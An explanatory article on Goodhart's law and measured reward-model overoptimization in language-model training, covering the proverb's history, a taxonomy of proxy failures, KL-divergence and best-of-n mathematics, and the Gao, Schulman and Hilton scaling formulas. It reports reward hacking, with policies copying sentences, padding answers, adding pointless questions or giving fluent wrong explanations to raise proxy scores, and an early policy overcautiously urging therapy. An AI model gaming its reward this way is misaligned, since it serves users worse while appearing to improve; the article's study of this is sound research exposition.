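# Measuring Goodhart's law in language-model training: the curves of reward-model overoptimization

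## Goodhart's law and the terms needed to measure it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated a version of it about monetary policy in 1975. Writers have since applied it to examinations, hospital statistics, citation counts and pandemic testing.

Goodhart's law is unusually easy to measure in the training of language models. Developers often train a language model to produce responses that score well with a second model, the reward model, which has learned to predict which responses people prefer. The responses improve at first, but if training goes on long enough, they get worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this stage overoptimization. Experimenters can control how strongly the training optimizes for the score and record both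 the score and a separate judgement of quality, so they can plot how the two change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plotted such curves and fitted formulas to them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

### From monetary targets to a proverb

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, which they could not set directly. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) that had so far moved most steadily with incomes and prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have weakened them anyway. But the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia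 conference in Sydney that year Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant it as a throwaway line, and by his own account it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The regularities were real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law is not a warning about spurious correlations, which would stop holding whether or not anyone acted on them.

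The familiar wording came later, and writers disagree about whom to credit. Gao and his co-authors trace the modern formulation to Keith Hoskin, while El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote it as the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's. Hoskin cast the law in terms of measures and targets instead of regularities, writing in a 1996 book chapter on accountability that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern cited that chapter a year later in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, and gave the law its now-familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart himself has kept to his 1975 wording, including in a paper he co-wrote on machine learning, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*.

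Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities, while Strathern's is about the worth of a single measure. Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree. The more universities come to expect it of every student, the less it distinguishes one student from another. The degree then carries less information, but the students may have learned just as much, and neither Goodhart's sentence nor Strathern's implies that they learned less.

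AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, took up the idea in the 2010s. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists Goodhart's law among the sources of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers never intended. The designer picks an objective that correlates with success at the task, but the correlation breaks down once a system optimizes the objective strongly. This can happen even if no people, such as bankers or students, change their behaviour in response to the target, because a thorough enough search will find ways to score well on the objective without succeeding at the task.

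### Four ways for a proxy to fail

That description covers several different failures. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separated them in a December 2017 blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed the scheme in more detail in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. Garrabrant's post illustrates all four types with examples from basketball.

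*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. Suppose a basketball scout recruits by height. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player of six foot three, because skill depends on much else. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting the highest scores partly selects for lucky errors. If ability and error vary equally and both follow the bell curve, a candidate who scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average. Every imperfect measure has this problem. It is also the mildest of the four types, since the candidate with the highest score still has the highest expected ability.

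*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a proxy is pushed outside the range where its relationship to the goal was checked. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. A rule that taller people play basketball better may fit the ordinary population well and still fail completely at his height. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two reasons for this. The rule may have been a simplification whose errors were too small to notice in the ordinary range, or the world may work differently outside it.

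*Causal Goodhart* occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy may not advance the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. Practice improves their skill (the proxy) but not their height (the goal). Garrabrant notes that one can test for this type by checking whether the problem disappears when one only selects existing cases with high proxy values, without trying to raise those values.

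*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with its own goals. If scouts recruit by height, hopeful players may lie about their height. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law in economics.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of the types of Goodhart's law in language models. The extremal type can occur if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training examples. The reward model may then learn that longer is better without limit, and it will keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. The causal type can occur if answers in the examples were long because they were informative. A language model can then get the reward for length by padding its answers.

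In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) expect regressional effects to appear first as optimization gets stronger, followed roughly in order by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. They offer this order as a rule of thumb, without data. If it is even approximately right, a proxy that passes every test under weak optimization has been tested only for the milder failures, and extremal ones may appear with little warning.

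### When, by how much, and in which direction

The proverb does not specify the point at which a proxy fails or the size of the failure. Taken literally, it is also false. *Goodhart's Law and Genies* (2010) objects to the word "any" with the example of eating to feel less hungry, a regularity that people put under pressure several times a day and that still holds. The proverb also does not specify what happens to the goal. As the proxy climbs, true quality might level off, so that further optimization is wasted effort, or it might fall, so that further optimization does damage.

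El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the effect of optimizing a measure depends heavily on how often it differs greatly from the goal, a detail the proverb omits. In their model, the measure M equals the goal G plus a discrepancy. An optimizer keeps only the top fraction of options by M, and they ask whether M and G still correlate within that fraction. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, the correlation fades extremely slowly. If very large discrepancies are much more common than under a bell curve, and more common than very large values of the goal, the correlation can turn negative, and stricter selection then makes the outcome worse.

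Their rules of thumb give very different limits for the two cases. Suppose a measure correlates with the goal at 0.99 before any selection. If the discrepancies are heavy-tailed, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may already be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, their formula allows the same measure to pick out roughly one option in fifty billion before the correlation becomes weak. These theorems assume a distribution and do not establish which one a given reward model has.

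Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes by what happens as selection on the measure becomes extreme:

| Outcome | What happens under extreme selection |
| --- | --- |
| No Goodhart | The measure still tracks the goal, and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure stops tracking the goal, but the goal reaches its maximum anyway |
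| Weak | The goal stays stuck below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The benign row describes the bell-curve case whenever the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Differences in score among the highest scorers are then mostly noise, so the measure no longer ranks them usefully, but as a group they are still far better than everyone else. A measure can therefore stop being a good measure, in Strathern's sense, without any harm to the goal. Finding out which row a language model belongs in requires optimizing it and observing the result.

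### Policies, preferences and reward models

A language model, given a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible response and then draws one. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *reference policy* is the model before the optimization began. It has usually already been trained on examples of good answers that people wrote.

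Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, and people are not very consistent when they score answers out of ten. They find it easier to compare answers, so annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Each choice gives a preference pair, which consists of the chosen response and the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on many such pairs, then trains the policy against that model.

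The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison. It supposes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives response A a 73% chance, a lead of 2 points 88%, and a lead of 3 points 95%. The reward model is a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. Training adjusts its scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. After training, it can score any response to any prompt, including kinds of response that no annotator saw.

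The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change its predictions. Gao and colleagues therefore shift each reward model's scores so that the reference policy averages zero. A score of 1.5 in their curves is a gain of 1.5 over the model before optimization.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

The simpler way is best-of-n sampling. The language model draws n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is the reference policy, and a larger n means stronger selection. The language model's parameters never change. OpenAI notes in a post on the mathematics of the method that it can compete with reinforcement learning, though it needs more computation for each answer. It also suits experiments, because n is the only thing to adjust.

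In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses that scored better than expected more probable. PPO also limits how far each update can shift those probabilities, so the policy moves away from its starting point in many small steps.

Each method produces a new policy that gives some responses more probability than the reference policy did and others less. This suggests a common measure of how much optimization has taken place.

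### Distance in nats

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each response y, take the natural logarithm of its probability under the optimized policy π divided by its probability under the reference policy. Then average over the responses that the optimized policy produces:

KL = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

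The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0.

Two outcomes are enough to see how it behaves. Say the reference policy gives a short answer half the time and a long answer half the time, and that after optimization it gives the long one 90% of the time. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

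If the policy gave only long answers, the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the most this shift can produce. Larger values require the policy to favour responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The OpenAI post gives the example of sampling from the reference policy until a response falls in a chosen set, then keeping that response. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's original probability. It is 4.6 nats for a set that comes up once in 100 tries, and ten nats for one that comes up about once in 22,000.

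Researchers often plot against the square root of the divergence, which Gao and colleagues call d, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance for modest changes. Its square root therefore roughly doubles when the change doubles. In the two-outcome example, moving from 50% to 60% long answers gives a divergence of 0.020 nats, while moving twice as far, to 70%, gives 0.082 nats, about four times as much. The square roots are 0.14 and 0.29.

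For best-of-n sampling, a short formula gives the divergence from n. For PPO, experimenters estimate it by sampling responses from the trained policy and comparing the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to them. Many training set-ups also add a KL penalty, so that the objective is the reward model's score minus a constant times the divergence. Moving further from the reference policy then improves the objective only if the score rises by more than the penalty does.

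The divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not in which direction. A model that shifted from half British spelling to nine-tenths British spelling would also have a divergence of 0.368 nats from its reference, though its answers would be neither better nor worse. This matters less within a single method, where the reward model supplies the direction.

### An amount, a proxy score and a true score

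Measuring Goodhart's law in this setting requires three numbers for each optimized policy. The first is the amount of optimization, normally measured by the KL divergence or d. The second is the proxy reward, the average score that the policy's responses get from the reward model used in training or sampling. The third is a true score for the same responses, from a judge not used in the optimization. Overoptimization is the part of the curve where increasing d further still raises the proxy score but lowers the true score.

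A developer who watches only the proxy score will see steady progress through that whole stretch. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified when it ranks outputs in a different order from the true objective. A gap between the proxy score and the true score can therefore be harmless. A proxy that gave every response double its true score would be very inaccurate but would still pick the best response every time.

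The amount of optimization and the proxy score are easy to obtain because both can be computed from the models. The true score is harder. In principle it should come from people, but people disagree, and neighbouring points on a curve differ so little that each point needs many comparisons. The earliest curves used human judges and have rather few points. Gao and colleagues instead used a larger reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. OpenAI's post adds that even human preferences can fail to capture what people really care about, but sets that problem aside.

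## The first curves, drawn with human judges (2019 to mid-2022)

The earliest of these plots showed a score against the amount of optimization, but had no separate judge. For a controlled test in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. They used its score as the reward for training GPT-2 to continue passages from books, and plotted the average score against the KL divergence from the original model.

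Because they knew this reward exactly, they could also estimate the best possible score at each distance from the original model. If r is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the original model's probability for each continuation by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. After training on two million continuations, PPO was still well short of that optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. As the policy moved further from the original model, the score kept rising but the text became less natural. The plot could not show this decline because it measured only the reward used in training.

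The same team also hired labellers to pick the best of four summaries, and used 60,000 of these labels to train one policy to summarise Reddit posts and another to summarise news articles. The problem this time was that both policies learned mainly to copy. They copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

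The researchers were less impressed than the labellers, and suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, researchers and labellers agreed only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% among the researchers themselves and 25% by chance. A curve based on these labellers' judgments would probably have appeared to show steady improvement, because the policies had learned to write summaries that passed this quick check.

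### A curve that turns down

Much of the same team tried again a year later and put more work into the labelling. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labellers on shared examples, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers and researchers then agreed on 77% of two-way comparisons in one test set, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

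They took an early version of their reward model and trained a series of policies against it with PPO, each with a different KL penalty. Coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the reference policy, respectively. The plot included a policy as far out as 250 nats. Labellers compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries the posters had written.

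Light optimization produced summaries the labellers liked better. With more optimization, their approval lagged behind the reward model's predictions and then declined, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

Some flaws that a policy could exploit were easy to find. In one test of a later reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the researchers took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end. The reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about two-thirds of the time. This may be because more than half of the training posts came from a relationships forum, where people ask for advice. A larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, preferred the original summary about three-quarters of the time.

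The team also used best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048, to compare optimizing against their reward models with optimizing against ROUGE, a standard automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE, and at a much lower level. The point where quality peaks therefore depends on the proxy, and a learned reward model was a better target than ROUGE.

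This was evidence of overoptimization, but it came from one kind of task, and the PPO curve came from a single early reward model. Nobody could predict from it where the peak would fall for a different reward model.

### Second reward models as judges

The next two studies relied less on human judges by training a second reward model on comparisons the first had not seen. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) did this for a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and answers questions with references. They first trained the model to imitate people using a text-only browser, then optimized it against a reward model with either PPO or best-of-n sampling.

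Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, even though the researchers had let PPO run to about 12 nats and best-of-64 amounts to only about 3.2. The researchers suggest that best-of-64 did better partly because it uses far more computation per question and can visit many websites before choosing an answer. They add that the reward model had learned mostly from answers by the imitation model and by best-of-n sampling, so it may have been harder for best-of-n to exploit than for PPO.

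They used the second reward model, which they called a validation model, to draw a finer curve. Its scores predicted the labellers' preferences well for best-of-n up to n = 64. They expected its scores to become too high at large enough n, and they trusted it less for policies trained with PPO.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They optimized policies against models trained on the first half and scored those policies with models trained on the second. In one run, the two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust to this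 divergence than smaller ones.

Bai and colleagues warn that these experiments are not conclusive, because both reward models may have the same weaknesses. They give a likely example, in which their reward models strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections to an honest admission of ignorance. If two reward models make the same mistake, a policy can exploit it without opening a gap between their scores, so the gap probably understates the problem. The gap is also a weaker finding than the one from the summaries, since the second score can lag behind the first without falling.

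As a partial check, crowdworkers compared versions of the policy from different points in training, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The policies improved a great deal, but by less than the reward models' scores had suggested. Earlier in the project, many policies had recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness while underoptimizing for helpfulness.

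They also found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of each training run, a regularity that shaped the later work. Policies of different sizes gave roughly parallel lines when the same reward models trained and judged them. If this held generally, a developer could train a small policy, measure the slope, and estimate the reward that a larger policy would reach at a given KL divergence. But the scores came from reward models, and the relation held best early in training, before the training and judging models disagreed. The finding mainly described how the proxy reward rises, and the shape of the true reward curve was still unknown.

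### How far best-of-n moves a policy

In its 2022 post on measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI set out the formula that gives the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling directly from n.

The derivation starts by replacing each response with its rank u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score below it on the proxy. A response with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. If ties never occur, the rank of a single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout that range.

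The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is the derivative of that, n × uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the ratio of the new density to the old one, because the old one is 1. Averaging its logarithm over the selected responses gives the KL divergence:

KL = average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

For the best of n draws, the average of ln u is −1/n. The result is

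KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Keeping only responses from the top 1/n of the distribution would give a divergence of exactly ln n. The formula gives a smaller divergence for best-of-n sampling because the best of n draws sometimes falls outside the top 1/n. For large n, the difference is almost exactly one nat.

| n | ln n | (n − 1)/n | KL divergence in nats | d, its square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
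| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Once n is large, doubling the number of samples adds only about 0.7 nats to the distance. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 responses per prompt to get that far, and nearly 500 million to match the summarization policy at 19 nats.

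The improvement per nat also differs between the two methods. Stiennon and colleagues had found that PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average proxy reward produced summaries of similar quality, but that the PPO policies had moved further from the reference policy. OpenAI's post states more generally that best-of-n sampling yields more improvement per nat at small distances.

The formula assumes that no two draws ever tie, which requires every response to have probability zero. OpenAI states this condition, but a language model can't meet it because it gives each possible text some positive probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound, so the true divergence can be smaller.

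A policy with only two possible responses, each with probability one half, shows how large the error can get. With n = 4, best-of-n sampling returns the better response 15 times out of 16. The true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. With n = 64, it returns the better response almost every time, and the true divergence is about 0.69 nats, its upper limit of ln 2, while the formula gives 3.2.

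For long responses the error is usually small, because a model seldom produces the same paragraph twice. It matters more for short answers, for models with little variety in their output, and for very large n. If the highest-scoring response has a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence can't exceed 6.9 nats, however large n is. The rightmost points on a best-of-n curve may therefore belong somewhat further left, at the same height.

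### One set of samples for every n

Those heights are the average true scores. Estimating one by running best-of-n sampling many times and averaging the winners' true scores is wasteful. Each run at n = 1,000 uses a thousand responses to produce one number, and the next value of n requires a new set of runs.

Nakano and colleagues described a better estimator in an appendix to *WebGPT*. It draws N responses once, ranks them by proxy score, and considers every possible group of n among them. The estimate is the average true score of the responses that have the highest proxy score in each group. The groups don't have to be listed, because a response's rank determines how many of them it wins.

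With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The lowest-ranked response wins none of them. The second wins one pair, the third wins two, and the top response wins all three of its pairs. Their weights are therefore 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. In general, the response of rank i wins whenever the other n − 1 members of the group come from the i − 1 responses below it, so its weight is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

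where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose the true scores of the four responses, in order of proxy rank, are 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 and 0.8. The reward model has put the truly best response second. The same four scores now give an estimate for every n:

| n | Weights, from lowest to highest proxy rank | Estimated true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.65 |
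| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.80 |

The estimate rises and then falls, which is a small example of overoptimization. Choosing among more responses helps until the one that the reward model overrates is picked too often.

The estimator is unbiased, or right on average, but it is less reliable when n is close to N. At n = 4 in this example, the estimate depends on a single response. To reduce this problem, researchers draw many more responses than the largest n they care about, where practical, and average over many prompts. Neighbouring points on the curve also share most of their data, so the curve can look smooth even when the estimates are imprecise.

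### The price of a human-judged curve

The estimator saves samples, but the responses still need true scores. A second reward model can provide these in moments, while people take much longer. The comparisons for *WebGPT* took about ten minutes each, because labellers had to check whether the references supported each answer's claims. At that rate, the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons come to about 3,600 hours. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeller hours on their training set. Both teams collected most of these comparisons to train reward models, and measuring a curve with human judges requires new ones.

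Neighbouring points on a curve differ so little that it takes many comparisons to tell them apart. Suppose labellers prefer one policy to a fixed baseline 60% of the time, and a slightly more optimized policy 62% of the time. For that difference to be twice its standard error, each policy needs about 4,800 comparisons. At ten minutes per comparison, that is 800 hours for one point and 16,000 hours for a curve with twenty points. Short summaries are quicker to judge, but they need just as many comparisons.

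Disagreement between judges makes human evaluation more expensive. The *WebGPT* labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers. When judges choose partly at random, measured preferences move towards 50%, which shrinks small differences further. Ziegler and colleagues had seen how noisy the results could be when their Reddit summarizer trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained on 30,000. Labellers' standards can also drift over a long project. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against this by including the same kind of baseline comparison in most batches, and found little change.

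Even a good curve would describe only one reward model. To learn how the peak moves with the size of the reward model or the amount of its training data, researchers need a new curve for every setting. Gao and colleagues say they did without human judges because the effects are small and measuring them takes many comparisons.

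## The 2022 experiment that fitted formulas to the curves

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had already trained on human comparisons for its instruction-following model InstructGPT. The gold model chose the better response in each pair to produce training data for smaller reward models, and it scored the policies that the team then optimized against those smaller models.

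### A reward model in place of people

The prompts also came from the InstructGPT project and covered a broad range of written instructions. The reference policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which the team had trained on human-written answers. The policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs. The team set aside a tenth of them for testing and trained proxy reward models on up to 90,000. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team excluded two even smaller ones because they did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices and did not follow the trend of the others.

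The gold model always chose the response with the higher score, however small the lead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a lead of 0.1 should win only 52.5% of the time. The team tried drawing labels at random to reflect this, but the results were noisier. Labels that always favor the higher score don't record the size of the lead, so the proxy's scores imply the wrong degree of confidence. The team corrected for this by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to bring the implied probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's.

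They also rescaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1, so a gold reward of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation over the reference policy. None of these adjustments can change which of n responses has the highest proxy score, so they don't affect best-of-n sampling. They probably don't affect PPO either, because the algorithm that updated the policy's parameters is insensitive to the scale of the reward.

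The gold model's labels are perfectly consistent, so careless labellers or disagreements between them can't explain the proxies' mistakes. The remaining causes are the proxies' smaller size, their limited data, and their use on responses unlike the ones in their training pairs. The consistent labels make the results easier to interpret than those of ordinary RLHF, but they also make the proxies' task easier. In the version published at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gao and colleagues add that the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization.

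For best-of-n sampling, the team used the estimator from *WebGPT* and calculated the KL divergence with a formula that depends on n but not on the reward model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which uses the same estimator, points out that different reward models therefore face the same optimization pressure at a given n, which makes their curves comparable. For PPO, the team set the KL penalty to zero in every experiment except the one that tested it. They mostly kept the algorithm's default settings and warned that other settings might produce different trends.

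### Two formulas with two coefficients each

The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, but the curves had different shapes. With R for the average gold reward and d for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted formulas are:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method, so the α values in the two formulas are not comparable. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope of the curve, and the average gain per unit of distance, R/d, falls by β with each additional unit. In the PPO formula, this average falls more and more slowly, by about 0.69β each time the distance doubles. Since ln 1 is 0, the PPO formula's α is the gold reward at a distance of one nat.

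The team tried various forms on the curves from their experiments with different reward model sizes and amounts of data, and kept the ones that worked best. They did not derive either formula from a theory. They suggest that α mostly reflects regressional Goodhart and β mostly extremal Goodhart, but this is an interpretation of the result.

The team says that the PPO formula probably does not hold near d = 0. Its slope, α − β − β × ln d, grows without limit as d approaches zero, so the first tiny movement away from the reference policy would have to improve the responses infinitely fast. This matters little in practice, because the predicted reward still goes to zero there. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula gives a gold reward of only 0.028 at d = 0.01.

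They tried two ways of fixing the defect. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) gives a slope of α at the start, but the resulting curves were substantially worse at extrapolating to larger distances. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have added a third coefficient. A power law, R = d × (α − β × d^γ), also starts with slope α and also needs a third coefficient, γ. The best fits had small values of γ, for which d^γ is close to 1 + γ × ln d. The power law is then approximately the logarithmic formula with different coefficients, so the third coefficient added little.

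With γ = 1, the same power law is the best-of-n formula, so the two formulas can be seen as members of one family that differ in how quickly the loss builds up with distance.

### Where the curves peak

Each formula gives the distance at which the gold reward is highest, and the height it reaches there. At the peak the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so

d at the peak = α / (2β)

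gold reward at the peak = α² / (4β)

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. These values of α and β are invented, but they give a curve of a plausible size.

| n | KL divergence in nats | d | Gold reward for α = 1, β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
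| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |

Sampling four responses gives more than half of the possible improvement, and sampling 64 gives over 90% of it. Going from 1,400 responses to 60,000 takes 43 times as much computation and reduces the improvement by about 7%. Under the formula, the improvement falls back to zero at twice the peak distance. In this example that is 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. In practice, the computation needed for sampling therefore limits overoptimization by best-of-n sampling.

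An appendix to the paper plots the predicted peak scores for reward models of different sizes. The plot's caption gives the height of the peak as α/(2β), but that is the peak's location. The correct height is α²/(4β), which is 1.25 in the example, whereas the caption's expression would give 2.5. The published conference version has the same error.

For PPO, setting the slope to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, so

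d at the peak = exp(α/β − 1)

gold reward at the peak = β × d

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5, or 20 nats. The curve returns to zero at d = 12.2, or 148 nats, which is about 2.7 times the peak value of d. PPO can move a policy that far, since the summarization policy reached 250 nats, so a developer who trains for too long can end up with a policy worse than the initial one.

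The PPO peak is hard to pinpoint because its location depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. Reducing β by 10%, from 0.4 to 0.36, would move the peak from 20 nats to 35. The same percentage reduction would move the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 nats to 7.7. But the PPO curve is quite flat near its top, so a developer who stopped at 20 nats when the peak was at 35 would lose only about 3% of the best achievable gold reward.

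### A prediction made before the data

Any formula with two free coefficients can fit a smooth curve reasonably well, so a more informative test is whether it predicts points that weren't used to choose it. The team chose the best-of-n formula when their data stopped at n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and compared the new points with curves fitted only to the earlier ones. They call this "a true advance prediction" and report that it was accurate.

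This is good evidence for the formula. For a reward model like the one in the example, whose peak lies just beyond n = 1,000, the earlier data would show only a curve that rises and flattens, so the formula would have to predict the decline. But the extrapolation was smaller than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because the formula uses d, which increased by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The team shows the agreement in a plot but doesn't quantify the errors.

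The PPO formula had an easier test. Gao and colleagues explain in the conference version that they chose its logarithmic form after seeing all the data. They then fitted α and β to the points at smaller distances and checked the curve against the rest. This tests whether the coefficients are stable, but they had already chosen the form to suit the whole range.

All these experiments used the InstructGPT prompts and GPT-3 models. The team mentions visually similar results in the *WebGPT* setting and lists confirmation in other settings as future work.

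### Larger reward models decline later

In the main sweep, the team held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the size of the proxy. Larger proxies gave higher peaks, and β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed roughly logarithmically with proxy size. For PPO, the same α worked for all sizes, and only β had to vary.

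With such trends, a developer could measure a few small reward models, extend the lines for α and β, and estimate the peak for a larger reward model before training a policy against it. A single curve, like the one from the summarization experiment, could not support such an estimate. The team also used the PPO formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model between rounds of optimization.

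If α is constant and only β varies between reward models, their PPO curves must all pass through the same point at one nat, where the gold reward equals α. Beyond that point, reward models with a smaller β do better, as expected, but below it the formula oddly predicts a higher gold reward for the worse reward models. This is probably another result of the formula's problems near the origin.

The logarithmic trends can't continue indefinitely. If β keeps falling by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in proxy size, it will reach zero at some finite size, and the formula will then predict that the gold reward never declines. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, so the experiment didn't test proxies larger than the gold model.

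More recent experiments also found that larger reward models generally help, though the trend was not always smooth. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes training policies to write stories, using judges that compare two stories and write out a verdict instead of giving a score. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered directly, larger judges led to stories that the gold judge rated higher, and the gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy. In a fit to these results, each doubling of the judge's size adds about 136 Elo points. Size also helped when the judges reasoned before answering, but the 8-billion-parameter judge produced a slightly higher peak rating than the 14-billion-parameter one.

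### More comparisons help, but without a clean law

The team trained reward models on different numbers of comparisons to test the effect of data. They used a proxy with 12 million parameters for the PPO runs, and every combination of proxy size and data size for best-of-n sampling. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization.

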